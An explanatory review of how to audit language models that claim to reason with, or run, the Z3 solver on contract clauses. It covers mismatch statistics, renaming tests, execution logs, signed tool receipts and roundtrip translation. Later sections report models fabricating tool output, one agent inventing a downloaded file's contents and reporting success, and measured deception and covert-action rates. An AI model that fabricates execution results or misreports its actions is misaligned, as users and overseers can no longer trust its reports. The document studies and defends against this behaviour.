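Another option is to choose assumptions from a fixed pool. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, give each candidate a weight and compute the set that explains the goal with the lowest total weight. A law firm could fill the pool with assumptions its lawyers have approved, give the contentious ones a high weight, and leave out the hypotheses themselves. But the program would then never find an assumption that nobody had thought of.

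A language model can also propose the assumption, and a solver can then check the two conditions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for abduction, includes a prompt for finding the one missing fact that would make a query provable or disprovable. The prompt doesn't allow rules as answers, so it could not produce A, which is a statement about all items and purposes.

### Removing constraints instead

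Wang and colleagues borrow the term "minimal correction subset", which in its established sense means a set of formulas to remove, not to add. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) defines a correction subset as a set of formulas whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and calls it minimal if it contains no smaller correction subset. For example, these three statements cannot all be true: the recipient returned every copy, the archive file is a copy, and the recipient did not return the archive file. Removing any one of them makes the other two consistent, so each is a minimal correction subset by itself.

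In a neutral case, P ∧ H and P ∧ ¬H are both satisfiable, so nothing needs to be removed from either, and the only minimal correction subset of each is the empty set. An off-the-shelf program for computing these subsets would therefore return only the empty set, leaving the lawyer nothing to examine.

Wang and colleagues cite *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), which uses correction subsets in the usual sense, to repair answers that contradict themselves or the source text. A language model drafts an answer and splits it into single claims. Logical, mathematical and temporal claims go to the Z3 solver, and vague or commonsense ones go to a panel of language models. If some claims conflict, the program goes through them in order of confidence, highest first, keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, and sets the rest aside. It then points out the rejected claims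 to the model, which rewrites its answer. The main experiments allow up to three rounds.

This takes one solver call per claim, so 20 claims take 20 calls, while checking every combination would take over a million. The rejected set is minimal, meaning that restoring any one claim brings back a conflict, but checking the claims in another order might have rejected fewer.

Leaving out the correction subsets lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on six benchmarks by an average of 5 points, or 6.8% in relative terms. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the admission test for American law schools, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 83.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The AR-LSAT puzzles state all their constraints and require no knowledge of law, although Singh and colleagues call the benchmark a legal domain. None of the other benchmarks uses contracts. The results therefore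 show that pinpointing a conflict can help a model fix it, but not that a program can find the premise a contract leaves out.

VERGE can accept an answer with such a gap. A claim scores 1 if the text entails it and 0.7 if the text allows but doesn't entail it. The program accepts an answer that scores at least 0.75 if its claims are consistent with each other. Under its formula, an answer with three entailed claims and one that is only allowed scores about 0.80. The language model also writes its own bridging axioms, for instance to turn "small" into a numerical limit, and no person approves them. For a contract, Wang and Gilpin would ask a lawyer at this step.

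## What a mismatch between model and solver shows

Suppose a model reads the encoding of the disclosure clause and answers "entailment", while Z3 returns "neutral". From cases like this, Wang and colleagues infer that the model reasoned informally and presented its answer as the result of symbolic execution. They may often be right, but the two labels alone don't establish it. The model could also have calculated badly, or Z3 could have run something slightly different from what the model read.

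### Where a mismatch can come from

According to Wang and colleagues, the model recognizes such clauses by their predicate names and answers from its general sense of them. If so, replacing every name with a random string should often change the model's answer but not Z3's.

The model may also have tried to compute the result from the formulas and made a mistake. Such mistakes should become more common as formulas get longer and quantifiers nest more deeply, and most should remain when the names are changed. The model should also miss real entailments, not only report false ones.

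The model and Z3 may also have worked from different formulas. In the study, the model read first-order logic, whereas Z3 ran Python code that the model had written and, in many cases, repaired after an error message. A repair can change the meaning. Take this invented pair:

    P:   ∀x (Info(x) → Returned(x))
    H:   ∀x ((Info(x) ∧ Recording(x)) → Returned(x))

P entails H, because if all information is returned, recorded information is too. Suppose the code puts documents and recordings in separate sorts, and Z3 rejects the code because Returned accepts only documents. The model fixes the error by declaring a second predicate, ReturnedRecording. The program now runs, but nothing connects the two predicates, so Z3 returns neutral. A model that read the original formulas and answered "entailment" would be right, but its answer would count as scope laundering. If this explains many mismatches,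 they should occur mostly in cases with repaired programs, and disappear when the model and Z3 receive the same file.

The prompt also asked for a result from a solver that the models may have had no way to run. This could explain why a model gave a label without running the solver, but not why the label is wrong. With a working solver, mismatches should nearly disappear. The answer key for *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic puzzles, came from models that had working solvers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both much newer than most of the contract models, worked as agents in coding software. Each translated every puzzle with the same modelling library and returned the answers that logic solvers computed from its translation.

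Some mismatches may only reflect how a study counts failed runs. If a program never ran, Z3 produced no label to compare with the model's answer. A study that counts these cases as mismatches will tend to report high rates for models that write bad code, and the rates will fall if it excludes them.

### What the published figures can settle

The error figures partly test the first explanation. If a model ignored the formulas and answered from what it knows about contracts, it should make much the same errors as when it reads the clause in English. The table shows two kinds of error, as percentages of all cases, for the model reading English, the same model reading formulas, and Z3.

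| Model | Neutral called entailment: English | Formulas | Z3 | Entailment called neutral: English | Formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 26.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 27.3 |

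With the formulas, all five models reported far fewer false entailments and missed more real ones. Both changes bring them closer to Z3. The wording of the formal prompt probably doesn't explain the changes, because the structured condition used the same prompt without formulas and produced more false entailments than the simple prompt did. So the models seem to have actually used the formulas, though unreliably.

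GPT-OSS and Z3 have almost the same error rates. Adding up the published figures shows that GPT-OSS wrongly answered neutral in 24.8% of cases and gave another answer when neutral was correct in 7.8%. For Z3 the sums are 25.2% and 8.2%. GPT-OSS therefore answered neutral at least as often as Z3 did, so for every case in which GPT-OSS reported entailment or contradiction and Z3 returned neutral, there must be another in which GPT-OSS answered neutral and Z3 gave a different label or none. Wang and colleagues count the first kind of case as scope laundering but report the second kind only where Z3 was right. This balance looks more like scattered mistakes, or differences in the code, than a habit of claiming too much.

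DeepSeek fits the general account even less well. Wang and colleagues hold that models fill gaps with assumptions, which should push their answers towards entailment or contradiction. By a similar calculation, DeepSeek wrongly answered neutral in 40.3% of cases when it read the formulas and wrongly moved away from neutral in only 5.1%, so it answered neutral more often than Z3. Claude, Qwen and Llama lean in the expected direction. Llama leans most strongly, wrongly moving away from neutral in 22.2% of cases and wrongly answering neutral in 9.2%.

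Failed programs explain a good part of the models' apparent lead over the solver. DeepSeek's solver errors add up to 31.3% and its invalid programs to 23.6%, for a total of 54.9%, which is almost exactly its published error rate of 54.7%. The figures for GPT-OSS and Qwen fit in the same way, so the study seems to have scored a program that gave no answer as a wrong answer. Dividing the solver's accuracy by the share of valid programs gives the last column here:

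| Model | Model-run | Solver-run, all cases | Solver-run, valid programs only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 59.0% |

On this calculation, DeepSeek's lead over the solver shrinks from 18.9 points to 4.9, GPT-OSS's from 5.0 to 1.1, and Qwen's from 20.8 to 11.9, while Llama's disappears. The comparison is rough because the model-run scores still cover all cases. If the pairs with failed programs were also hard for the models, their lead on the remaining pairs would be larger than these figures. Llama's 59.0% is also uncertain because one table in the study gives its solver error rate as 63.2%, while the accuracy in another implies 57.9%.

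Claude had no invalid programs, so this correction leaves its score unchanged, but its figures also conflict. The solver's errors on Claude's encodings add up to 12.0% in the breakdown by type, while the published overall rate is 25.5%. Claude's own errors when reading the formulas add up to 19.8%, against the 17.0% implied by its accuracy. The solver is therefore 7.8 points more accurate than Claude according to the breakdown (88.0% to 80.2%), but 8.5 points less accurate according to the accuracy table (74.5% to 83.0%). The solver's two figures could both be right if about 13.5% of its runs returned something other than a label, such as "unknown". Wang and colleagues don't report this, and it wouldn't explain the conflict in Claude's own error figures. The discrepancy matters because Claude's 83.0% is the highest accuracy in the study and the best-looking case for reasoning without the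 solver.

The laundering rates have a similar problem. Qwen's rate falls from 52.5% to 28.6% when Wang and colleagues exclude invalid inputs, which at least confirms that the higher figure includes cases where Z3 gave no label. But the published share of invalid programs, 15.6%, is too small to produce the drop. Suppose that 52.5% is a share of all cases, and that every invalid program counted as laundering. Removing them all gives:

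    (52.5 − 15.6) / (100 − 15.6) = 43.7%

To get down to 28.6%, about a third of Qwen's programs would have to be invalid.

The laundering rates may not be shares of all cases. The published errors imply that DeepSeek answered entailment or contradiction in only about 17% of cases. Its laundering rate is at least 15.3%, so if that were a share of all cases, nearly all of those answers would have to conflict with Z3. Even the 17% is uncertain, because DeepSeek's errors add up to 45.4% in the breakdown but its accuracy implies 35.8%. The rates are more plausibly shares of the answers that claimed entailment or contradiction. GPT-OSS's 15.3% would then be about 5 in every 100 of all its answers, rather than 15. Even on this base, Qwen's drop is too large unless the excluded cases stayed in the total.

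### Renaming the predicates

Totals like these can't show whether a particular answer came from the meaning of the clause or from the form of the formulas. Renaming the symbols comes closer to showing this. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* points out that a renamed formula is logically identical to the original but gives no hint of what the symbols stand for. Wang and colleagues did not try this with their contracts, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

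Names are likely to matter. People tend to accept an argument as valid when they find its conclusion believable, which psychologists call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies that found the same effect in language models. In one, models choosing among conclusions to a syllogism favored the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. A reader of contracts would find the hypothesis about the disclosure clause plausible.

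The most informative test on recent models is in automated planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models formal descriptions of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. The models had to write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, without any tools, and a separate program checked each plan. The team generated 360 new tasks and then replaced all the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. The number of tasks each model solved fell as follows:

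| Model | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

A conventional planning program, which ignores the meaning of names, solved 234 tasks both with the original names and with random strings in their place. With random strings, DeepSeek-R1 lost two fifths of its solutions and GPT-5 a quarter, so both had relied heavily on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%. In four of the eight kinds of task, it sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. In the other four, it solved 134 tasks with random strings and 141 with the original names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

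These results make it hard to say that models generally answer from meaning and not from form, but they may understate the problem for contracts. A model solves a planning task by producing one plan that works, which is like producing a countermodel. A model that claims an entailment has to be right that no countermodel exists, and it could be good at producing plans but poor at judging when there is no countermodel.

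*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) also found that obscuring the names in a game's rules only mildly reduced models' ability to work out the game's state several steps ahead. Random strings did less harm than numbered placeholders such as term1 and term2, possibly because models mix up placeholders that look so alike. A researcher who renamed contract predicates P1, P2 and P3 might therefore see a drop in performance caused by the similarity of the new names rather than the loss of meaning.

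Other results are worse for the models. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the rules of a programming language with unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual keywords, and asked them to predict what a program would do. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right 8.4% of the time, or 21.8% when it reasoned step by step under the same set of rules. Using symbols that the model reads as single units didn't help, so the way it splits up unfamiliar symbols was not the main cause. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) disguised whole problems without changing their logic. Performance fell by roughly 20% to 30% for reasoning models, including GPT-5, and by 45% to 50% for the others, while undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both versions. Some of that loss may come from failing to see through the disguise, which is a different skill from deduction.

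The renaming results support the informal-reading explanation more strongly for older and smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B (both from 2024), than for the strongest recent ones. None of these figures comes from the five contract models, so they give only a rough idea of how renaming would affect the laundering rates.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't establish how the model reached it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews experiments in which the prompt biased a model towards an answer and the model justified that answer without mentioning the bias. The paper's own method is to insert an error into a model's written reasoning and see whether what follows changes. For example, if someone changes "P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable" to "P ∧ ¬H is satisfiable" in the reasoning on a contract and the model still answers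 "entailment", that line probably didn't lead to the answer. According to the paper, how much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on how hard the task is, so a result on easy clauses may not hold for difficult ones.

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), models wrote formal steps while a program blocked invalid deductions. Sometimes the derivation stalled, and the model gave the right answer anyway. The researchers could tell that the answer was an informal guess because the formal steps never reached it.

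*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested the closest parallel to a claimed solver run. It gave models random formulas with 75 true-or-false variables and no everyday meaning to reason from. The prompt told each model that it was a logic solver and asked whether the formula was satisfiable, how many branches the search had taken (points where a solver guesses a variable's value) and how many conflicts it had met (points where it has to back up). With a real solver, the typical number of branches rises steeply as the formulas approach about 4.26 conditions per variable, then falls again. For most models, the reported counts stayed low or fluctuated without a peak. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose sharply, but its judgments of satisfiability were poor.

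Zhang and colleagues conclude that the numbers are largely a by-product of the generated text and don't measure a search. But the prompt required numbers, so a model could comply only by counting something or inventing a figure. The contract prompt put models in a similar position by requiring a result from running Z3.

The same experiments only partly support the idea that mismatches are failed calculations. The models tended to call formulas satisfiable whether or not they were. In the contract study, a pair is neutral when both checks come out satisfiable, so this tendency would produce too many neutral answers, as DeepSeek did. Scope laundering requires the opposite mistake, calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. GPT-4 Turbo made that mistake when it simulated Z3 in the earlier experiments, by trying one value and stopping, so failed calculation can't be ruled out as a cause of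 scope laundering either. But formula size is unlikely to explain mismatches on contract clauses, because Zhang and colleagues found the sharpest limits above 25 variables, and the encoding of the disclosure clause has four predicates.

### Claims to have run something

A mismatch means that the model and Z3 gave different labels. It doesn't show whether the model falsely claimed to have run a program, because a model can make that claim and still give the same label as Z3, or give a different label without making the claim.

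*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which the model invented output and presented it as the result of executing code. In others, the model answered a question about algebra or a short piece of code without mentioning how it got the answer. The study treats only the first as fabrication, though it adds that nothing in the second kind of answer tells the user that no program ran. A bare "entailment" in the contract study falls somewhere between the two, because the model hasn't written that it ran Z3 but is replying to a request to do so. Wang and colleagues report the labels but not the wording of the answers, so readers can't tell how many contained an explicit false claim.

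Even an explicit claim may result as much from the surrounding software as from the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models' failed runs and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a request to use a tool and a final answer in the same piece of text. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model in the contract study, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's built-in format for tool calls.

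The same thing could happen with Z3. A model might write code for the solver and then, without waiting for it to run, write the label it expects the code to produce. If the software never runs the code, the reader sees a program followed by what looks like its result.

Models also seem more likely to give false answers when they have no option to report failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items in which the model has to call a tool and the tool returns nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either asserted a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined and gave a made-up reason. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a corrupted, outdated or empty value. After comparing several protective prompts, Sethi and colleagues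 concluded that having a named failure state to report is what matters.

The contract task had three labels, none of which meant "I did not run the solver". The prompt for model-run reasoning might have allowed such an answer, but Wang and colleagues don't print it. If it didn't, the laundering rates partly measure what models do when they have no way to say they didn't run the solver.

Still, models do sometimes make false claims when they could easily have reported a problem. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't download a file because the download tool was unavailable. It made up the contents, saved them in a local file and reported success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. OpenAI tested both models on tasks that they could not complete, and measured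 how often they gave deceptive responses:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

These tests are designed to provoke the behavior. In a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use, an automatic monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On OpenAI's own test data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive responses. Deception here covers more than false claims of execution, and some of the cases are minor.

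OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it could not finish a task, so the improvement suggests that training can reduce the problem, but newer models still have it. When Anthropic screened 886 working sessions of a near-final Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, the most frequent recurring fault was stating an unverified guess as fact, which came up 41 times. A legal answer that calls an entailment proven based on a guess would have this fault and would also falsely claim that the entailment had been checked, although not every guess stated as fact includes such a claim.

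### Intent

OpenAI's definition of deception covers any response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By that standard, a false report of a solver run is deceptive even if a badly written parser caused it. Anthropic's research on honesty uses a narrower test, which is whether a model generates statements it believes to be false. If a model miscalculates and sincerely reports "unsatisfiable", it is wrong but not lying by this test.

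Some experiments do provide evidence about what information a model had when it answered. In one test in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a model takes measurements with one tool and reports them to an auditor with another. If the report differs from the measurement, the model had the true value in its context when it wrote the false one, though it could still have copied the number wrongly. Across 24 test environments, Apollo Research found covert actions at an average rate of 5.12% for o3, 2.46% for GPT-5, and 28.36% for a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful.

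The contract study has no equivalent of the measurement. A model that never ran Z3 had no solver result to misreport, so a wrong label can't show that it misreported one. Its answer might still have claimed a solver run that its own reasoning had ruled out. Evidence for that would have to come from its reasoning trace, for example a statement that no solver was available, followed by an answer that cites the solver's output. Wang and colleagues publish no such traces, and their definition of scope laundering doesn't require any.

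## How mismatches are detected

The most direct test for a mismatch is to run the solver on the file that the model read and compare the solver's label with the model's. Using one file for both rules out differences between the formulas and the solver code. Such differences may explain some of the mismatches in the contract study.

### Running the encoding again

An auditor can do this in four steps:

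1. Write the premise P and hypothesis H in the solver's own input language, make any repairs, and freeze the file. Nobody changes it after this, including the model.
2. Give the model that file and store its label before running the solver. The permitted answers should include "I could not run a solver".
3. Run the consistency check and both satisfiability checks on the same file, with a fixed solver version and time limit. Record errors and "unknown" separately from "neutral".
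4. Count how often each pair of labels occurs.

The counts for 100 cases might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model's answer | Z3: entailment | Z3: contradiction | Z3: neutral | No valid result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 26 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 42 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Neutral | 3 | 1 | 34 | 4 | 42 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 46 | 12 | 100 |

The model and Z3 agreed in 70 cases. In 12, the model answered entailment or contradiction but Z3 returned neutral, and Wang and colleagues count these cases as scope laundering. In 4, the model answered neutral and missed a constraint that Z3 found. In 2, the model and Z3 gave opposite answers. The remaining 12 programs failed, so they produced no result to compare with the model's answer.

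The laundering rate depends heavily on what the auditor divides the 12 laundered answers by:

| Divided by | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 12.0% |
| Cases with a valid program | 88 | 13.6% |
| Answers of entailment or contradiction | 58 | 20.7% |
| The same answers, valid programs only | 50 | 24.0% |
| Cases where Z3 returned neutral | 46 | 26.1% |

If the auditor also counts the 8 committed answers whose programs failed, the rate becomes 20 out of 58, or 34.5%. A published rate is therefore hard to use without the full table. A lawyer who has received an answer of "entailment" or "contradiction" would want the 24.0% rate, or 28.0% with the two opposite answers included. For comparing models, 26.1% is better because it doesn't depend on how many neutral pairs the test set contains.

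Re-execution needs no human labels, and it catches every valid case in which the model's label conflicts with the formulas. It can't catch a correct label that the model guessed, or an unfaithful encoding, since the model and Z3 both work from that encoding.

### Why agreement proves little

With only three labels, some agreement is due to chance. In the invented table, a model that answered at random, but gave each label in the same proportion, would agree with Z3 on about 39% of the valid cases. The model could also have agreed with Z3 by answering from its knowledge of contracts, where that knowledge gives the same label as the formulas.

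When a model also writes the encoding, its agreement with the solver can mean less, because the model may have done some of the solving itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. The models had instructions to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the reasoning traces they did at least some of it themselves by trying values and ruling them out.

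Most of the programs then recomputed the answer, but 47 printed an answer from the trace. Of these, 26 printed the correct answer and passed the usual test of checking the output. Agreement between such a program and the model's own answer is no evidence that the answer is correct, because the program contains the model's answer.

Independent programs can repeat the model's mistakes too. In 84 cases, the trace had reached a wrong answer and the judge, a language model, found no sign that the program had copied from it. In 37 of those, the program printed the same wrong answer. Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some subtle copying. Alternatively, the model may have misread the problem once and used that reading in both the trace and the program. Similarly, a model that misreads a contract clause could produce a wrong encoding and a wrong label that match.

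Warnings in the prompt reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. The researchers then tried replacing people, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the amount of solving in the traces by 97% with no loss of accuracy, but they tested it with only two models and two kinds of scheduling problem. A contract clause has few such values to hide, so an auditor has to change the formulas instead.

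### Editing the encoding

If a model works from the formulas, its answer should change when an edit changes what follows from them, and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose the agreement in the disclosure example has a second clause, which says that the agreement states every purpose for which either party discloses information. The encoding now contains the earlier assumption B as a premise:

    P:  ∀x ∀p ((C(x) ∧ U(x, p)) → D(x, p))
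    B:  ∀x ∀p (D(x, p) → S(p))
    H:  ∀x ∀p ((C(x) ∧ U(x, p)) → S(p))

As before, P and B together entail H. The auditor works out the label for each edited version, confirms it with Z3, and only then gives that version to the model in a fresh session:

| Edit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Delete B | Neutral |
| Replace B with its negation | Neutral |
| Replace H with its negation | Contradiction |
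| Replace the predicate names with random strings | Entailment |
| Replace the names and delete B | Neutral |

Deleting B brings back the customer list that the recipient uses for a merger the agreement never mentions, so H no longer follows.

Negating B gives the premise ∃x ∃p (D(x, p) ∧ ¬S(p)), meaning that the other party disclosed something for a purpose that the agreement doesn't state. This doesn't contradict H, because H is true if the recipient never uses anything for that purpose. If the recipient does use a confidential item for it, P is still true but H is false. The label is therefore neutral. An auditor who expected "contradiction" and didn't check with Z3 would mark a correct answer as a failure.

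For the renamed version, C, U, D and S might become vokt, remli, sanup and togwe:

    P:  ∀x ∀p ((vokt(x) ∧ remli(x, p)) → sanup(x, p))
    B:  ∀x ∀p (sanup(x, p) → togwe(p))
    H:  ∀x ∀p ((vokt(x) ∧ remli(x, p)) → togwe(p))

The file must not contain comments or other English that would reveal the subject. The strings should also look different, since numbered placeholders seem to confuse models more than random strings do.

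Combining edits helps separate the possible causes of a mistake. Suppose that, with B deleted, a model still answers "entailment" when the file uses the name DisclosedForPurpose but correctly answers "neutral" when the file uses sanup instead. The English names have probably led it to supply the missing premise. If it gets both versions wrong, it may just be bad at working with the formulas. One pair of answers could be chance, so the auditor needs to repeat the test over many encodings.

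In a longer encoding, it may not be obvious which premises the proof depends on. Z3 can list a set of premises sufficient for "unsat", and the auditor can delete one of them. The label may still not change, because other premises may support the same conclusion, which is another reason to run Z3 on every edited file. It also helps to occasionally delete an irrelevant premise, such as a clause on governing law, because otherwise a model could do well by answering "neutral" whenever something seems to be missing.

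In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for numerical problems. They took 346 textbook problems, made five versions of each with different numbers, and recomputed the answers, so that remembering the printed answer would not help. No model did significantly worse on the new versions, but the researchers caution that this doesn't rule out an advantage from familiarity.

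A model that reads formulas well can pass every edit test without running a solver, so these tests can't confirm a claim that Z3 ran.

### Records of the run

A model can write "I ran Z3 and it returned unsat" whether or not Z3 ran, so the sentence is not evidence that it did. Ran and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark in atmospheric science and found solutions that described running code although no code appeared to have run. The benchmark had scored these as ordinary calculation errors. In their own tests, which required models to produce answers by executing code, they found fabricated execution only rarely and only in smaller models.

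Evidence that a solver ran has to come from the software that runs it. It is useful to check whether that software's log contains a solver call. Across the 13 models in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, those with a larger share of runs without a tool call also tended to fabricate tool use more often (rank correlation of 0.88).

The log should contain the solver's raw output as well as the call, because a model may assert a value that the tool never returned. It should also include the exact input file, the solver version and the settings. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to report, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. However, the model still writes that status itself, so the raw output is needed to check it.

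The log also has to come from a run on the encoding that the lawyer has. A model might run Z3 on an early draft, change a formula, and report the old result. The lawyer can detect this by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from files. In practice, any change to a file, even to one bracket, gives a different hash. If the hash in the log matches the hash of the lawyer's copy, Z3 ran on that encoding.

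*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that produces such records automatically. When the model requests a tool, separate software runs it and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't make a valid receipt for a call that never happened. Anyone who has the key could still forge one, so a client who distrusts the provider needs more evidence than the receipt. The signature also doesn't directly cover the receipt's field for the number of results, so a solver's "unsat" should be part of the hashed output, not just in a summary field.

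A signed receipt shows that the solver returned a result, while a certificate lets someone check the result without trusting the solver. For "sat", the certificate can be an assignment of values that makes the formula true. For "unsat", it can be a proof that a small program verifies step by step. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) define a sound checker as one that accepts a result only if it is correct. Their definition is for formulas with only true-or-false variables, and certificates can be harder to produce and check for formulas with quantifiers.

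Each of the three labels needs two certificates:

| Label | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A world where P is true, and a proof that P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable |
| Contradiction | A world where P is true, and a proof that P ∧ H is unsatisfiable |
| Neutral | A world where P and H are true, and one where P is true and H is false |

Here P stands for all the premises together. The world where P is true rules out an inconsistent encoding. In the entailed version of the disclosure example, the proof takes only a few lines:

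    1. C(a), U(a, b), ¬S(b)    from ¬H, naming the item a and the purpose b
    2. D(a, b)                 from P and line 1
    3. S(b)                    from B and line 2
    4. contradiction           from lines 1 and 3

If someone deletes B, line 3 has no justification and the checker rejects the proof.

*SCOPE* (2026), a theorem-proving system unrelated to scope laundering, checks Lean proofs with a separate program. The program compiles each proof, lists its axioms, and rejects any proof that depends on the axiom Lean uses for unfinished goals. It then compiles the proof again with two settings turned off. When on, these settings let Lean treat undeclared names as new variables, so a misspelled name may compile and change the theorem.

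None of these records shows that the encoding is faithful to the contract, or that the answer the user reads matches the solver's output.

### Translating there and back

Checking whether an encoding is faithful is harder, because there is usually no correct encoding to compare it with. Besides comparing versions from different stages or different models, one can translate the encoding back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* tests this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, makes three translations, each in a separate session with no memory of the others:

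1. The rule becomes a formula, F1.
2. F1 becomes an English sentence.
3. That sentence becomes a second formula, F2.

The rule passes if Z3 finds F1 and F2 logically equivalent. If they differ, a language model examines both English texts and both formulas, and picks the first translation that changed the meaning. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones, and checks again, for up to three rounds. The percentages of rules that passed were:

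| Rules and translating model | No repair | Start again | Repair, own diagnosis | Repair, Claude's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Targeted repair worked best when Claude made the diagnosis. On Claude's wildlife rules, however, its small lead over starting again disappeared in repeat runs. GPT-5.2 located the fault in the first translation in 83% of traffic rounds and 97% of wildlife rounds, mostly because it was prompted to check that translation first and stop at the first fault.

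These percentages measure how often F1 and F2 agree, and a bad encoding can pass this check. Suppose the contract reads "if asked, the recipient returns all copies" and F1 omits the condition. Translating F1 accurately back into English gives "the recipient returns all copies", and translating that sentence accurately gives F1 again. F1 and F2 will match whenever the second and third translations are both accurate, however wrong F1 is. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an omission if the third translation repeats it.

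A failed check therefore always involves a fault in the second or third translation. It is still useful as indirect evidence about F1, since a rule that the model gets wrong in the third translation may well have caused errors in the first. Many of the repairs also left F1 unchanged, because Claude attributed the failure to the third translation in 55% of rounds on traffic and 60% on wildlife, and repairing that translation changes only F2. So the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% doesn't mean that the encodings improved by that much.

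A further check suggests that passing the equivalence check is some evidence of a faithful translation. A small language model compared each original rule with the English translation of F1 and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, it flagged rules that failed the equivalence check 1.45 to 2.52 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the area of law. Across all repair methods, it still flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, though it was not trained on legal text and is unreliable.

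One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's encodings without knowing how Z3 had classified them. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 3 had minor faults and 8 were faithful, so most failures in this small sample were false alarms.

Similar tests on other notations also show that closer agreement between formulas does not guarantee closer agreement in meaning. In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino had language models translate 48 short scenarios from English into a formal notation, back into English, and then into the notation again. For one notation, ODRL, giving GPT-5-mini the formal schema raised the match between the two encodings by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the similarity between the original and reconstructed English by 0.20.

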